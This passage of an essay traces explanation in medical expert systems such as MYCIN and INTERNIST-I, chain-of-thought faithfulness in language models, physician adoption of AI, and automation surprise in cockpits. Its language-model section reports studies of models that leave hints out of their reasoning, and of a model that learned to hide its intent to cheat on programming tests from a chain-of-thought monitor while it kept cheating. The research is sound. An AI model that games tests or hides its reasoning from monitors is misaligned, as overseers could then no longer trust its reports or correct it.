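The trace worked better for experts who were correcting the program, as Gorry had hoped. Davis demonstrated this by removing a rule from MYCIN and running a case. The program wrongly listed *Pseudomonas* as a possible cause. An expert used HOW to go down the tree and found that the rule for *Pseudomonas* had applied because the organism's category was unknown. Two rules could have determined the category, but both had failed, one of them because the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. The expert concluded that a rule was missing and began to type one in. A demonstration with a planted fault is weaker evidence than a trial on real errors, but the expert could manage without a justification because he knew the medicine and could supply one himself.

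Davis thought only some programs could produce such a trace. His counterexample was a diagnostic program based on Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a disease after a new finding. Suppose 10 patients in 100 have a disease, and a certain symptom appears in 80 per cent of those who have it and 20 per cent of those who don't. Of the 100 patients, 8 have both the disease and the symptom, and 18 have the symptom without the disease. A patient with the symptom therefore has an 8 in 26 chance of having the disease, or about 31 per cent. The program repeats this calculation for many diseases and symptoms, without subgoals or medical rules that a user could follow. Davis found it hard to imagine what it could reply to a physician who interrupted it to ask why, because physicians do not usually reason this way.

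He was right that such a program has no chain of goals, but it can still give a partial explanation. In the example, the symptom is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. A program could list the findings in order of this ratio, and a physician who knew no probability theory could see which had counted most. The list would not include a strategy or a justification, but neither did MYCIN's traces.

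### Rebuilding the program to explain more

Clancey wrote a program to justify MYCIN's rules by connecting them to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of the infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program restated the evidence in each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as one or more of these steps. For the rule about alcoholism, it printed that organisms from an alcoholic's mouth and throat can reach the lungs, and that an alcoholic has weakened defences. The reader still had to know how bacteria get from the lungs to the brain.

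Explaining the order of the questions required more drastic changes. Clancey and his colleagues reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which separated the plan of diagnosis from the medical facts. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983) report in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* that the plan had 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and that 74 "metarules", none of which mentioned medicine, determined how to carry out each task. Under one metarule, for example, the program asked about any feature that characterises the latest finding.

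In a sample consultation, a patient has a headache and NEOMYCIN asks how severe it is. If the user types WHY, the program replies that it is trying to characterise the data just obtained, and that severity is a characterising feature of headache. The user can then type ABSTRACT to see the same reason as a general principle that applies to any finding. Later the program asks whether the patient has been in hospital recently. Asked WHY, it replies that it is completing the picture with general questions about the patient's medical history, whereas MYCIN would have given a rule about some organism.

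The reorganisation took many hours of discussion with the rules' original authors, because only they could tell what some of the conditions were for. Even then, ordinary program code controlled some of NEOMYCIN's behaviour, which the program could not explain until the researchers rewrote that code as tasks and metarules. Trials showed that users had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy. Hasling and colleagues did not test whether anyone made better decisions with these explanations.

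William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached the problem of justification by changing how the program was written. He worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes informal trials in which medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. One user asked why the program was temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer the question himself, explaining that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

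The existing program could give only a trace of its steps. If a user typed "why?" when the program asked for the level of calcium in the blood, it printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. Some of its other explanations described internal record-keeping, such as adding a condition to a list, which physicians would not regard as a medical step. The programmer had known the reason for checking calcium but had not put it in the program, which worked without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

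He therefore built XPLAIN, a system in which one program writes the adviser and records its reasons. XPLAIN starts from causal facts about the heart and general principles of treatment. One principle is to reduce the dose when a patient has a finding that causes the same danger as the drug. XPLAIN searches the causal facts for matches. Low potassium and too much digitalis both make parts of the heart more likely to take over the heartbeat from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The principle therefore applies, and XPLAIN adds a step to the adviser that checks potassium and lowers the dose if potassium is low.

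When the finished adviser asks about potassium and the user types "why?", it uses this record to give the causal reason. If the user then asks why it is asking for the calcium level, it gives a shorter answer that refers back to potassium, since the two cases are alike. XPLAIN therefore took some account of the earlier conversation, which MYCIN did not.

If one of the causal facts given to XPLAIN were false, XPLAIN would write a bad step and print a tidy derivation of it. Swartout also did not address the problem of users misunderstanding the program's questions. In his trials, one user hesitated over whether a patient's kidney function was "stable" when it was abnormal but not changing. A user who misunderstands such a question enters a wrong fact, and a trace back to that fact shows only that the user supplied it, which MYCIN worded as "You said so".

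None of these changes settled how much to tell a particular person. TEIRESIAS had let users skip steps by typing a number after WHY. Davis measured the distance covered by each rule as the negative logarithm of its certainty factor, reasoning that a rule true by definition tells people nothing new. If three rules in a chain have factors of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3, their distances are 0, 0.11 and 1.20. The last rule makes up 92 per cent of the total, so the program can pass over the other two quickly. Davis admits that the measure ignores what the user already knows. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, add that people seldom used the feature because they had to specify the level of detail themselves.

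Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype gives each concept a score for complexity and another for importance, and users rate their expertise from 1 to 10. The program uses the scores to choose which concepts to mention, and a high importance score can override the limits on complexity. In one example, the program explains how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. It tells a user with an expertise of 3 that the gland raises the level of calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, it adds that the calcium comes from the breakdown of bone and passes into the urine. A user with an expertise of 7 who asks about the bone gets an account of the cells that break it down and the chemical signal that activates them.

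The system builders had to assign the scores by hand, and a single number is a crude description of what a person knows. A kidney specialist, for example, may have forgotten most of what she learned about bone. The prototype also accepted only commands in a fixed format. But its short explanations are accurate, since they leave out intermediate steps without inventing new ones.

### Faithful explanations

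MYCIN's traces were faithful to the reasoning that produced its output because the explanation facility translated the same rules that the inference engine had executed. Davis put accuracy first among his design criteria, ahead of making the explanations easy to understand. He writes that he was tempted to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive or hard to justify to a physician, but resisted because a touched-up trace would be useless for finding errors.

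The traces did not cover everything MYCIN did. It chose drugs partly by a procedure that kept the number of drugs and their side effects low while covering all the likely organisms. Much of that procedure was in LISP code that TEIRESIAS could not examine, so a physician could follow the diagnosis rule by rule but learn much less about why MYCIN chose one drug over another.

Swartout pointed out that explanations written in advance can easily become unfaithful to the program. A programmer attaches the text to a part of the program, and the program displays it whenever that part runs. If someone later changes the code but forgets to update the text, the explanation no longer matches what the program does. Such prepared text may be much easier to read than a translated rule, but the user cannot tell when it is out of date.

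An explanation can be faithful to a program's reasoning even when that reasoning is unsound. If the program used a bad rule, a faithful trace allows the user to see that the rule is bad. An unfaithful explanation may give excellent reasons that played no part in producing the answer, so checking them doesn't show the user whether the program's actual reasoning was sound.

### The written reasoning of language models

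Language models are often better at hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. A chain of thought resembles one of MYCIN's traces and is much more pleasant to read, but it is produced differently. A language model writes text in small pieces, and a large network of calculations selects each piece based on all the text so far. The chain of thought is part of the output of those calculations, not a record of them. Because each piece depends on the earlier text, the written steps may help produce the answer. They may also make little difference to an answer the network would have reached anyway.

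To test whether a model's explanation includes what influenced its answer, experimenters can introduce an influence and check whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and rearranged the options in the examples so that the right answer was always first. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that this reduced accuracy by up to 36 per cent, and that the models' written reasoning justified whichever option they had chosen without mentioning the order.

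Those older models had not been specially trained in reasoning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer ones in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. They asked a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours one of the answers. If the model switched to the suggested answer, presumably because of the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in these tests, models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

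A model's explanation can be sound even if it omits a hint the model used. If a model takes the answer to a sum from a hint and then writes out a correct calculation, anyone can check the calculation, so it hardly matters where the answer came from. The omission is more serious when the reader cannot check the answer independently. For example, a model might give an applicant's irregular income as its reason for recommending that a loan be refused, when it actually based the recommendation on the applicant's postcode. A loan officer would find the stated reason plausible and have no cause to look for another.

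*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study that traced the internal calculations of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases the model had produced a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer already given in the prompt. The researchers could tell this from their diagram of the calculations, but not from the model's text.

Another kind of test changes the written steps. Suppose a model has written that 17 × 6 = 102, and an experimenter changes the 102 to 112 and lets the model continue. If the final answer is wrong by a corresponding amount, the model was using the written step to calculate it. If the answer is still right, the model must have reached it another way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* injects errors this way, and its full title states that the difficulty of the task affects how much the text matters. *One Faithful Pass* reports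 a similar pattern from other work, in which the written steps affect the answer more when the problem needs more computation and when the model has been trained in reasoning.

*One Faithful Pass* nevertheless goes too far in concluding that the chain of thought was never the model's own reasoning, because if a planted error carries through to the answer, the text was part of what produced it. The results fit better with the view, reported in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. On easier problems, a model may go on writing long after it has settled on an answer, which some researchers call "performative" reasoning. A user who reads only the text may have trouble telling performative reasoning from faithful reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* therefore compares how important each step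 appears with how much it contributes to the answer.

Such comparisons are harder than they were for MYCIN, whose history tree was a complete record that anyone could use to check an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers have such a standard only for tasks built for the purpose. It also compares testing a step by changing the written text with testing it by removing the knowledge behind the step from the network. The results are related, but neither test can simply replace the other.

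Training can make written reasoning less faithful, as Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the program quit before the tests ran. A second model read the chain of thought, and the researchers penalised the first model when its text revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Swartout found a similar fault in prepared text, which can stay the same when the program changes, whereas here training changed the explanation and the cheating continued.

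*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, proposes a different target. In its test, an experimenter changes the factors presented as decisive in a model's chain of thought, then runs the model again. In the loan example, the experimenter would give the applicant a steady income and leave the postcode unchanged. If the model still recommends refusal, income was not the deciding reason. A developer could reward a model for passing this test during training. The model could not pass just by leaving the postcode out of its chain of thought, because the score depends on what it recommends when the facts change.

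## Whether opacity kept medical expert systems out of use

The MYCIN team believed that physicians had rejected earlier advisory programs, which relied on statistics alone, largely because those programs could not explain their advice. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the team's account of trying to bring its programs into clinics, calls this a firm conviction but acknowledges that the team could not prove it without a controlled study in a working clinic. The team never ran such a study with MYCIN. The evidence is a survey of what physicians said they wanted and the histories of several programs, only some of which gave reasons for their advice.

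### What physicians said they wanted

*An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports the answers of 146 physicians to a questionnaire, although the MYCIN team later recalled 200. Of the 146, 85 had registered for a two-day tutorial on artificial intelligence in medicine that Stanford held in August 1980. The other 61 were the 41 per cent who replied from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians.

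The physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). These are nine of them:

| A consultation program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
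| make tests and therapies more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Respondents rated explanation highest, and the ratings hardly differed between private and academic physicians, or between those who knew computers and those who did not. The respondents were also more receptive to computers than their reputation suggested. They accepted an average of 5.5 of the eight possible medical uses of computers they were offered, although surgeons accepted only 4.35. Of 17 possible effects of consultation programs, they tended to expect only three bad ones: more government control of medicine, higher costs, and patients blaming the program for errors.

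Half of the tutorial's participants filled in the questionnaire again at the end. Their average rating of the 15 demands had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, while the order of importance stayed the same. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians were serious about these demands. But the participants may have learned what to ask for during two days with researchers who built such programs. That could explain the higher ratings, but not why explanation ranked first, since it already ranked first before the tutorial.

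The sample is a bigger problem, because more than half of the 149 physicians approached separately did not reply, and those who disliked computers may have been less likely to answer. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledge that they cannot generalise with certainty to the whole profession, since nearly all their respondents were academics or had academic connections. But they see no reason to expect a national survey to give very different results.

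The questions also did not make physicians choose between explanation and accuracy. No physician can promise never to make an incorrect diagnosis, so those who disagreed that a program must never make one were only accepting that it would make some mistakes. The researchers could have tested which quality mattered more by asking whether physicians would prefer a program that was right in 90 cases out of 100 and gave no reasons, or one that was right in 80 and gave them. Teach and Shortliffe nevertheless conclude that physicians will reject a program that gives dogmatic advice, however accurate it is. The physicians' ratings support only the weaker claim that they would like explanations.

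### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

MYCIN had the feature that physicians ranked first, and it also gave good advice. Michie and Johnston describe a trial in which MYCIN and nine doctors of varying experience each prescribed treatment for ten difficult cases. Meningitis experts then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them. Victor Yu and colleagues published the results in 1979. The eight judges found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65 per cent of their ratings, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases.

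Eight judges rated each prescriber on ten cases, so MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50. The difference is too small to prove that MYCIN was better, but MYCIN had clearly reached the level of the specialists. The judges saw only the prescriptions, so the trial measured the quality of the advice and not the effect of the explanations.

The MYCIN team intended to test the program on hospital wards next, but *Major Lessons from This Work* records that they never did, and that they stopped developing its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978. So ward physicians never had the chance to reject MYCIN; its builders decided that physicians would find it unacceptable, for what *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* calls "mundane reasons".

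To consult MYCIN before prescribing an antibiotic, a physician would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on another Stanford computer. MYCIN shared a machine with other research projects, and when that machine was busy a consultation could take between half an hour and an hour. A physician who knew the crucial fact about a patient could not enter it until the program reached the relevant question.

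Few physicians felt they needed the help, either. Most seemed satisfied with their own choices of antibiotics, although the team had considerable evidence that physicians often chose the wrong ones. Other reasons had nothing to do with users. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, money to extend the program's knowledge was hard to find, and the researchers preferred to start work on a new system.

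All of this comes from MYCIN's builders, who were predicting how physicians would behave. But they had argued for years that explanations would win physicians over, so they had no motive to play down their importance. Their account is good evidence that the ability to explain was not enough. It does not show whether physicians would have used a faster MYCIN that gave no reasons.

### A program that gave no reasons

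A program by the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds offers better evidence on that question. They built it to diagnose the cause of sudden abdominal pain, which may be appendicitis, a perforated ulcer or nothing serious. It used Bayes' theorem, so it was the kind of program that Davis thought could not usefully answer a physician's "why?"

*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) compared a computer program with the hospital's doctors on 304 patients as they arrived. The program was right in 91.8 per cent of cases (about 279 patients), and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6 per cent (about 242). If the doctors had ignored such a program because it gave no reasons, they would have missed some very good advice.

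Michie and Johnston blame a lack of explanations for doctors' reluctance to use an abdominal pain program that their superiors pressed on them. They give no source and do not name the program, though the description fits de Dombal's. Elsewhere in their book, they report that two hospitals in Brighton asked on their own initiative for an abdominal pain system, which Sussex University built with de Dombal. Its main use at the time was to train junior surgeons. Someone at those hospitals evidently wanted the system, although the junior surgeons may have had little say.

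Later trials show that the lack of explanations did not keep the program out of hospitals. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a study at eight centres with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Diagnostic accuracy rose from about 45 per cent before the computer arrived to about 65 per cent when doctors could use it, and the rate of operations that found nothing wrong fell by half. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain at Middlesbrough General Hospital* (Scarlett, Cooke and colleagues, 1986) reports two years of use by the surgical staff, with substantial benefits compared with the year before.

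Some of the improvement in diagnoses may have come from careful recording rather than the computer, because doctors had to record each patient's symptoms in a standard way before the program could calculate anything. A comparison of two periods also cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the hospitals. Junior doctors do not choose freely when they take part in a trial organised by senior colleagues, so Michie and Johnston could be right that many of the users were reluctant. But the trials do refute the stronger claim that doctors will not work with a program that gives no reasons. The doctors in these trials were surgical staff, and surgeons were the least accepting specialists in Teach and Shortliffe's survey.

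### INTERNIST-I and the Greek Oracle

INTERNIST-I was developed at the University of Pittsburgh to cover all of internal medicine. Jack Myers, an eminent diagnostician, supplied much of its knowledge. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports that the program had profiles of more than 500 diseases, each listing the findings that may accompany the disease.

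The program gives each disease a score by adding and subtracting points. For example, recent alcohol consumption, a tender upper right abdomen, jaundice and a fever add 10, 10, 4 and 1 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, according to how strongly each suggests the disease. A patient with all four therefore scores 25. Most people with the disease also lose their appetite, so the program subtracts 15 points if this patient has not. It subtracts another 10 if the patient also has a finding of medium importance that the disease does not explain, which brings the score to 0. The program then compares the score with those of other diseases.

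Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-I on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It did about as well as the patients' hospital doctors but worse than the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal. They judged it too unreliable for clinical use. They listed its inability to explain its "thinking" among its faults, but it also sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong cause and had difficulty with illnesses that affected several parts of the body. These other faults gave physicians good reason not to rely on it yet, even if they could have followed every step of its reasoning.

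INTERNIST-1 was also slow. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that a case usually took 60 to 90 minutes. The user had to translate the findings in the patient's record into the program's vocabulary, enter them, and wait for the result. Only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run the program directly.

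Miller came to think that the whole idea of such a consultation was wrong. Early developers followed a "Greek Oracle" model, in which the physician brings the whole problem to the program and waits for its verdict. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), Miller and Masarie argue that this ambitious model contributed to the poor acceptance of the developers' systems. Miller points out in his history that few physicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they face a difficult case. They usually need help with one part of it.

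Quick Medical Reference (QMR), the successor to INTERNIST-I, ran on a personal computer and used the same disease profiles. A physician could look up which diseases resemble gout, or enter a few puzzling findings and get a ranked list of possible causes within seconds. A physician who already suspected a disease could enter that disease and see which of the patient's findings it explained, which expected findings were missing and what to check next.

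The critics of the Greek Oracle complained about who controlled the consultation, and a program that explained its verdict perfectly could still have kept the physician waiting for an hour. But their remedy, QMR, was also easier to follow. INTERNIST-I had kept lists of the findings for and against each disease to calculate its scores, and QMR showed such lists to the physician. Since control, speed and clarity all improved together, we cannot separate their effects using QMR's history.

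### Programs that people did use

Researchers removed the medical rules from MYCIN and used the remaining general-purpose inference engine to build PUFF, a program of about 100 rules for diagnosing lung disease. Michie and Johnston report that PUFF was in routine use at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, where doctors checked all its reports and signed 85 per cent of them without changes.

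PUFF and MYCIN reasoned in the same way, but PUFF took most of its data from a spirometer, the machine that measures a patient's breathing. It also produced a report that a doctor would otherwise have had to write, and the doctor could check the report against the measurements and correct it. How well users could follow the rules is unlikely to explain why PUFF came into use and MYCIN did not, but PUFF required much less work from its users.

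The MYCIN team drew the same lesson when it built ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans. The team first studied how information moved through Stanford's cancer clinic. Physicians there already filled in a paper form at each visit, so the team made the computer screen look like the form. Physicians began using the program in May 1981. After half an hour of training, they spent five to seven minutes per patient at the terminal instead of filling in the form by hand.

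ONCOCIN displayed a brief justification for each recommended dose, but the complaints and requests its builders describe were about other matters. Physicians were annoyed when the program interrupted them with extra questions, and they objected when it required them to justify even tiny changes to a dose, such as those made to suit the available pill sizes. They also asked for a printed note of each visit, which saved them from having to dictate one, and the builders write that this feature immediately made the program more attractive.

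The only account of these reactions comes from ONCOCIN's builders, who wrote it when the program was still handling few patients. The program also gave justifications throughout, so physicians already had explanations and may not have mentioned them for that reason. A fair test would have required a second version without the justifications.

Outside medicine, Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called R1 to plan the layout of its computers, which meant fitting about a hundred components into cabinets and connecting them correctly. Michie and Johnston report that some staff resisted it at first because they doubted it would work, but later accepted it as a useful assistant. The job was difficult and extremely boring, so few people wanted to keep it for themselves. Staff could also check a layout against the cabinets and cables without knowing how R1 had reached it. A physician who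 prescribes an antibiotic, by contrast, may have to wait days to learn whether it was the right one, and a recovery doesn't prove that it was, because some patients would have recovered anyway.

### Liability, professional standing and upkeep

Michie and Johnston suggest another reason physicians might avoid these programs. If a patient sued, a doctor who had followed the computer's advice without asking for an explanation could only tell the court that the computer had told him to. This fear would make explanations valuable even to a doctor who trusted the program completely. But the survey offers little evidence of such a fear. Physicians leaned slightly towards thinking that consultation programs would not cause serious legal and ethical problems, and Michie and Johnston themselves note that many doctors had helped enthusiastically to build them.

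Some observers thought that doctors feared for their jobs and prestige. Teach and Shortliffe's respondents thought it unlikely that the programs would reduce the need for specialists or lower patients' opinion of physicians, though people may not admit such fears on a questionnaire. The respondents more readily accepted programs that assisted them than programs that took over their own work, as one would expect if professional standing mattered to them. Explanations might help here too, because a physician who has heard the program's reasons still makes the decision.

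Even a program that physicians liked could fail because of the work needed to keep its knowledge up to date. In the five years after the MYCIN team stopped work, manufacturers introduced a new group of antibiotics that changed the treatment of many common infections. MYCIN's knowledge base did not include them, so its advice soon became out of date, but it would have explained its recommendations of the old drugs as clearly as before.

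Miller explains that INTERNIST-I's knowledge lasted longer because the signs of an untreated disease change over decades or centuries, whereas the best treatments may change within a few years. Only about 1 to 3 per cent of what the program needed to know about a typical disease changed each year. Even so, a contributor needed two to four weeks of full-time work to write the profile of one disease, after reading between 50 and 250 articles. By 2010, building and maintaining the profiles had taken about 50 person-years. A hospital that bought such a program would have depended on someone else to keep paying for that work.

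In 1994, Miller wrote in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that there was still no single diagnostic system in widespread use. He added that this was misleading, because many simple diagnostic systems and some complex ones had spread widely. That pattern fits the histories of PUFF and ONCOCIN, which did limited jobs within work doctors already did.

### Two meanings of explanation

Even when users wanted an explanation, designers may have given them the wrong kind. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years observing people who built expert systems. In a 1992 essay on medical computing, she argued that designers tended to blame users when a system went unused, instead of asking whether it suited the users' work.

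She later studied a project at Pittsburgh to build a computer system that would explain migraine to patients. The designers and doctors treated explanation as giving patients medical facts about the condition and its drugs. Patients wanted to know what the headaches meant for their own lives, and some feared they had a brain tumour. A correct account of how a migraine begins would not answer that fear. Patients did not always mention it to their doctors, so a system built from what doctors usually told patients could easily fail to address it.

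These users were patients asking about an illness, whereas MYCIN's users were physicians asking about a program's advice. But both groups of designers made a similar mistake, since MYCIN's WHY command gave a goal where a physician might have wanted a medical reason. Forsythe's work therefore makes it harder to infer from Teach and Shortliffe's survey how an explanation interface should be designed. Physicians who gave explanation the highest rating may have been thinking of the kind of conversation they have with a colleague, which a printed chain of rules would not have given them.

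Her findings are also the best defence of the original belief that opacity kept physicians away. If the explanations in early systems did not give users what they wanted, the failure of a program that had them does not prove that good explanations would have made no difference. To test this, someone would have had to watch physicians use MYCIN at work and see what they asked.

### Whether validation can replace explanation

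In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should not insist on explanations where it can measure results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. They were right to prescribe both because they had good evidence that the drugs worked. London also points out that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation can lead doctors to adopt a useless treatment. He thinks a diagnostic program needs careful testing for its intended use, and that a program nobody can explain may be better than an understandable one if it is more accurate.

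De Dombal's program is a good example in support of London's argument. It outperformed senior doctors on 304 patients, and a doctor who refused its advice until it produced a medical theory would have put a principle ahead of the patients' health.

Testing can miss dangerous flaws in a program, as a well-known case from pneumonia research shows. Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how researchers had trained several programs to predict which patients would die of pneumonia, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One program produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma as emergencies and gave them intensive care. If a hospital had used the rule to send these patients home, some of them might have died. A neural network made the most accurate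 predictions, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and nobody could read it to find out.

London can reply that tests on old records are not enough, and that a trial must measure what happens when doctors act on the advice. Such a trial would have exposed the mistake about asthma, but perhaps only after it had harmed patients. Someone who could read the rule could object to it before the trial began. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because an aspirin tablet made today works like one made fifty years ago, while a diagnostic program's success depends on the patients, treatments and records around it. MYCIN's good result in 1979 did not guarantee that its advice would still be good after the new antibiotics arrived.

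A trial also measures how often a program is right, but a physician has to decide about one patient. If a program is right in 92 cases out of 100, the physician cannot tell from its record alone whether today's patient is one of the other eight. An explanation might help, if it shows that the program ignored something important or relied on false information. London's argument refutes the view that doctors should never follow advice that nobody can explain, but explanations may still help doctors find the cases the program gets wrong.

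### Physicians and language models

Physicians now use programs that are much harder to follow than de Dombal's. In a survey that the American Medical Association published in 2025, 66 per cent of nearly 1,200 American physicians said they had used some form of AI in their work in 2024, up from 38 per cent in 2023. In a survey of more than 2,000 British general practitioners that the Nuffield Trust and the Royal College of General Practitioners published in late 2025, only 28 per cent said they used AI at work.

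Not all of these tools are language models, and most of the uses are not diagnostic. The American physicians were more likely to use AI to write notes and other records (21 per cent) than to help with a diagnosis (12 per cent). A physician can check a draft note against her own memory of the appointment without knowing how the program wrote it. ONCOCIN's users also liked getting printed notes, and in both cases the appeal was the time saved.

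These figures count against the premise that people distrust or avoid a machine because they cannot follow it. No physician can follow the calculations inside a language model, yet physicians have adopted these models quickly. A language model is available on a phone at any hour, accepts ordinary English and answers within seconds, so it removes most of the obstacles that led the MYCIN team to give up.

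Physicians may still care about reasons despite these figures. When a physician asks a language model why it suggests a diagnosis, the model gives a fluent answer in medical terms and can take follow-up questions, which is closer to a conversation with a colleague than anything MYCIN could print. The answer may not report what produced the suggestion, and the physician usually cannot tell. Physicians may therefore be relying on these programs partly because the programs seem to satisfy the demand for explanations that came first in 1980. To find out, researchers would have to ask physicians whether they would use the same model if it gave only its conclusions.

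## Automation surprise in the cockpit

Airline pilots had less choice about using automation than physicians had about using MYCIN, because the flight management system came with the aircraft. Most were glad to have it. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of crews at two American airlines who flew the Boeing 757, an early "glass cockpit" airliner, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. Wiener writes in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the equipment was reliable and worked "as advertised" but required more planning, choosing and monitoring than older cockpits did.

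Sarter and Woods report that about 55 per cent of the pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them. Wiener summed up his results in the three questions that crews in glass cockpits most often asked about the automation: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

### What counts as an automation surprise

An automation surprise occurs when automation acts, or fails to act, in a way its operator did not expect. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) traces such events to a gap between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it is set up to do. The gap may go unnoticed for a long time. Crews usually discover it from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, for example when the aircraft flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off.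 Woods and Sarter extended Wiener's list with questions they had heard from pilots, including "How did I get into this mode?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

An automation surprise differs from a malfunction because the equipment works as designed. Degani and Heymann's *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* describes pilots who report a surprise as a malfunction and ask a mechanic to repair the autopilot, which "always checks OK". Malfunctions can also surprise a crew, and some surveys count those cases as automation surprises, which makes their totals harder to interpret.

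A mode error is an action that suits one mode but is taken while the machine is in another. For example, a driver makes a mode error by pressing the accelerator to go forwards while the car is in reverse. Mode errors cause many surprises, but a pilot can also be surprised without making a wrong input.

Inattention is hard to separate from not knowing the automation's rules as a cause of surprise. Degani and Heymann report that some pilots blame a surprise on their own lack of attention, and a pilot who never looks at the mode labels does miss information. But a pilot who reads every label correctly can still be wrong about what the aircraft will do next if he or she doesn't know the rule that determines it. That pilot also may not expect a change, and so has little reason to look for one.

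The designers of the flight management system wrote its rules, so if a pilot asks why the aircraft stopped climbing, an engineer can look up the answer. Some designers told Woods and Sarter that their system was logical to them and that other people just didn't understand it. By contrast, nobody wrote AlphaZero's network by hand, and researchers had to search for its concepts. Aviation now has systems of this kind too. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) mentions neural networks that produce flight plans for airline dispatchers, who mostly cannot see how the programs arrived at them.

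Even someone who knows an autopilot's rules may not foresee everything that follows from them. Degani and Heymann argue that designers and certification officials do their best, but that their methods, such as simulations and "what-if" questions, cannot cover every possible interaction between a pilot and an autopilot.

### How a surprise develops

One cause of automation surprise is the number of modes. The flight management system that Sarter and Woods studied, on the Boeing 737-300, offered at least five ways to change altitude. Pilots have to know how each one works, when to use it and how to switch to another. Modes can also change without a command, so pilots cannot work out the current mode just by remembering which button they pressed last.

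Some targets are also hidden from view. The pilot can always see the values dialled into the panel, but the keyboard unit stores others on pages that it displays one at a time. A pilot who enters a lower speed on the cruise page may assume it also applies to the descent. But the descent page keeps its old value, and if that value is higher, the aircraft speeds up when it begins to descend.

One crew in Sarter and Woods's survey had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did not change the cruise altitude stored in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed dropped from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out why. After they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, and this set off an alert at air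 traffic control.

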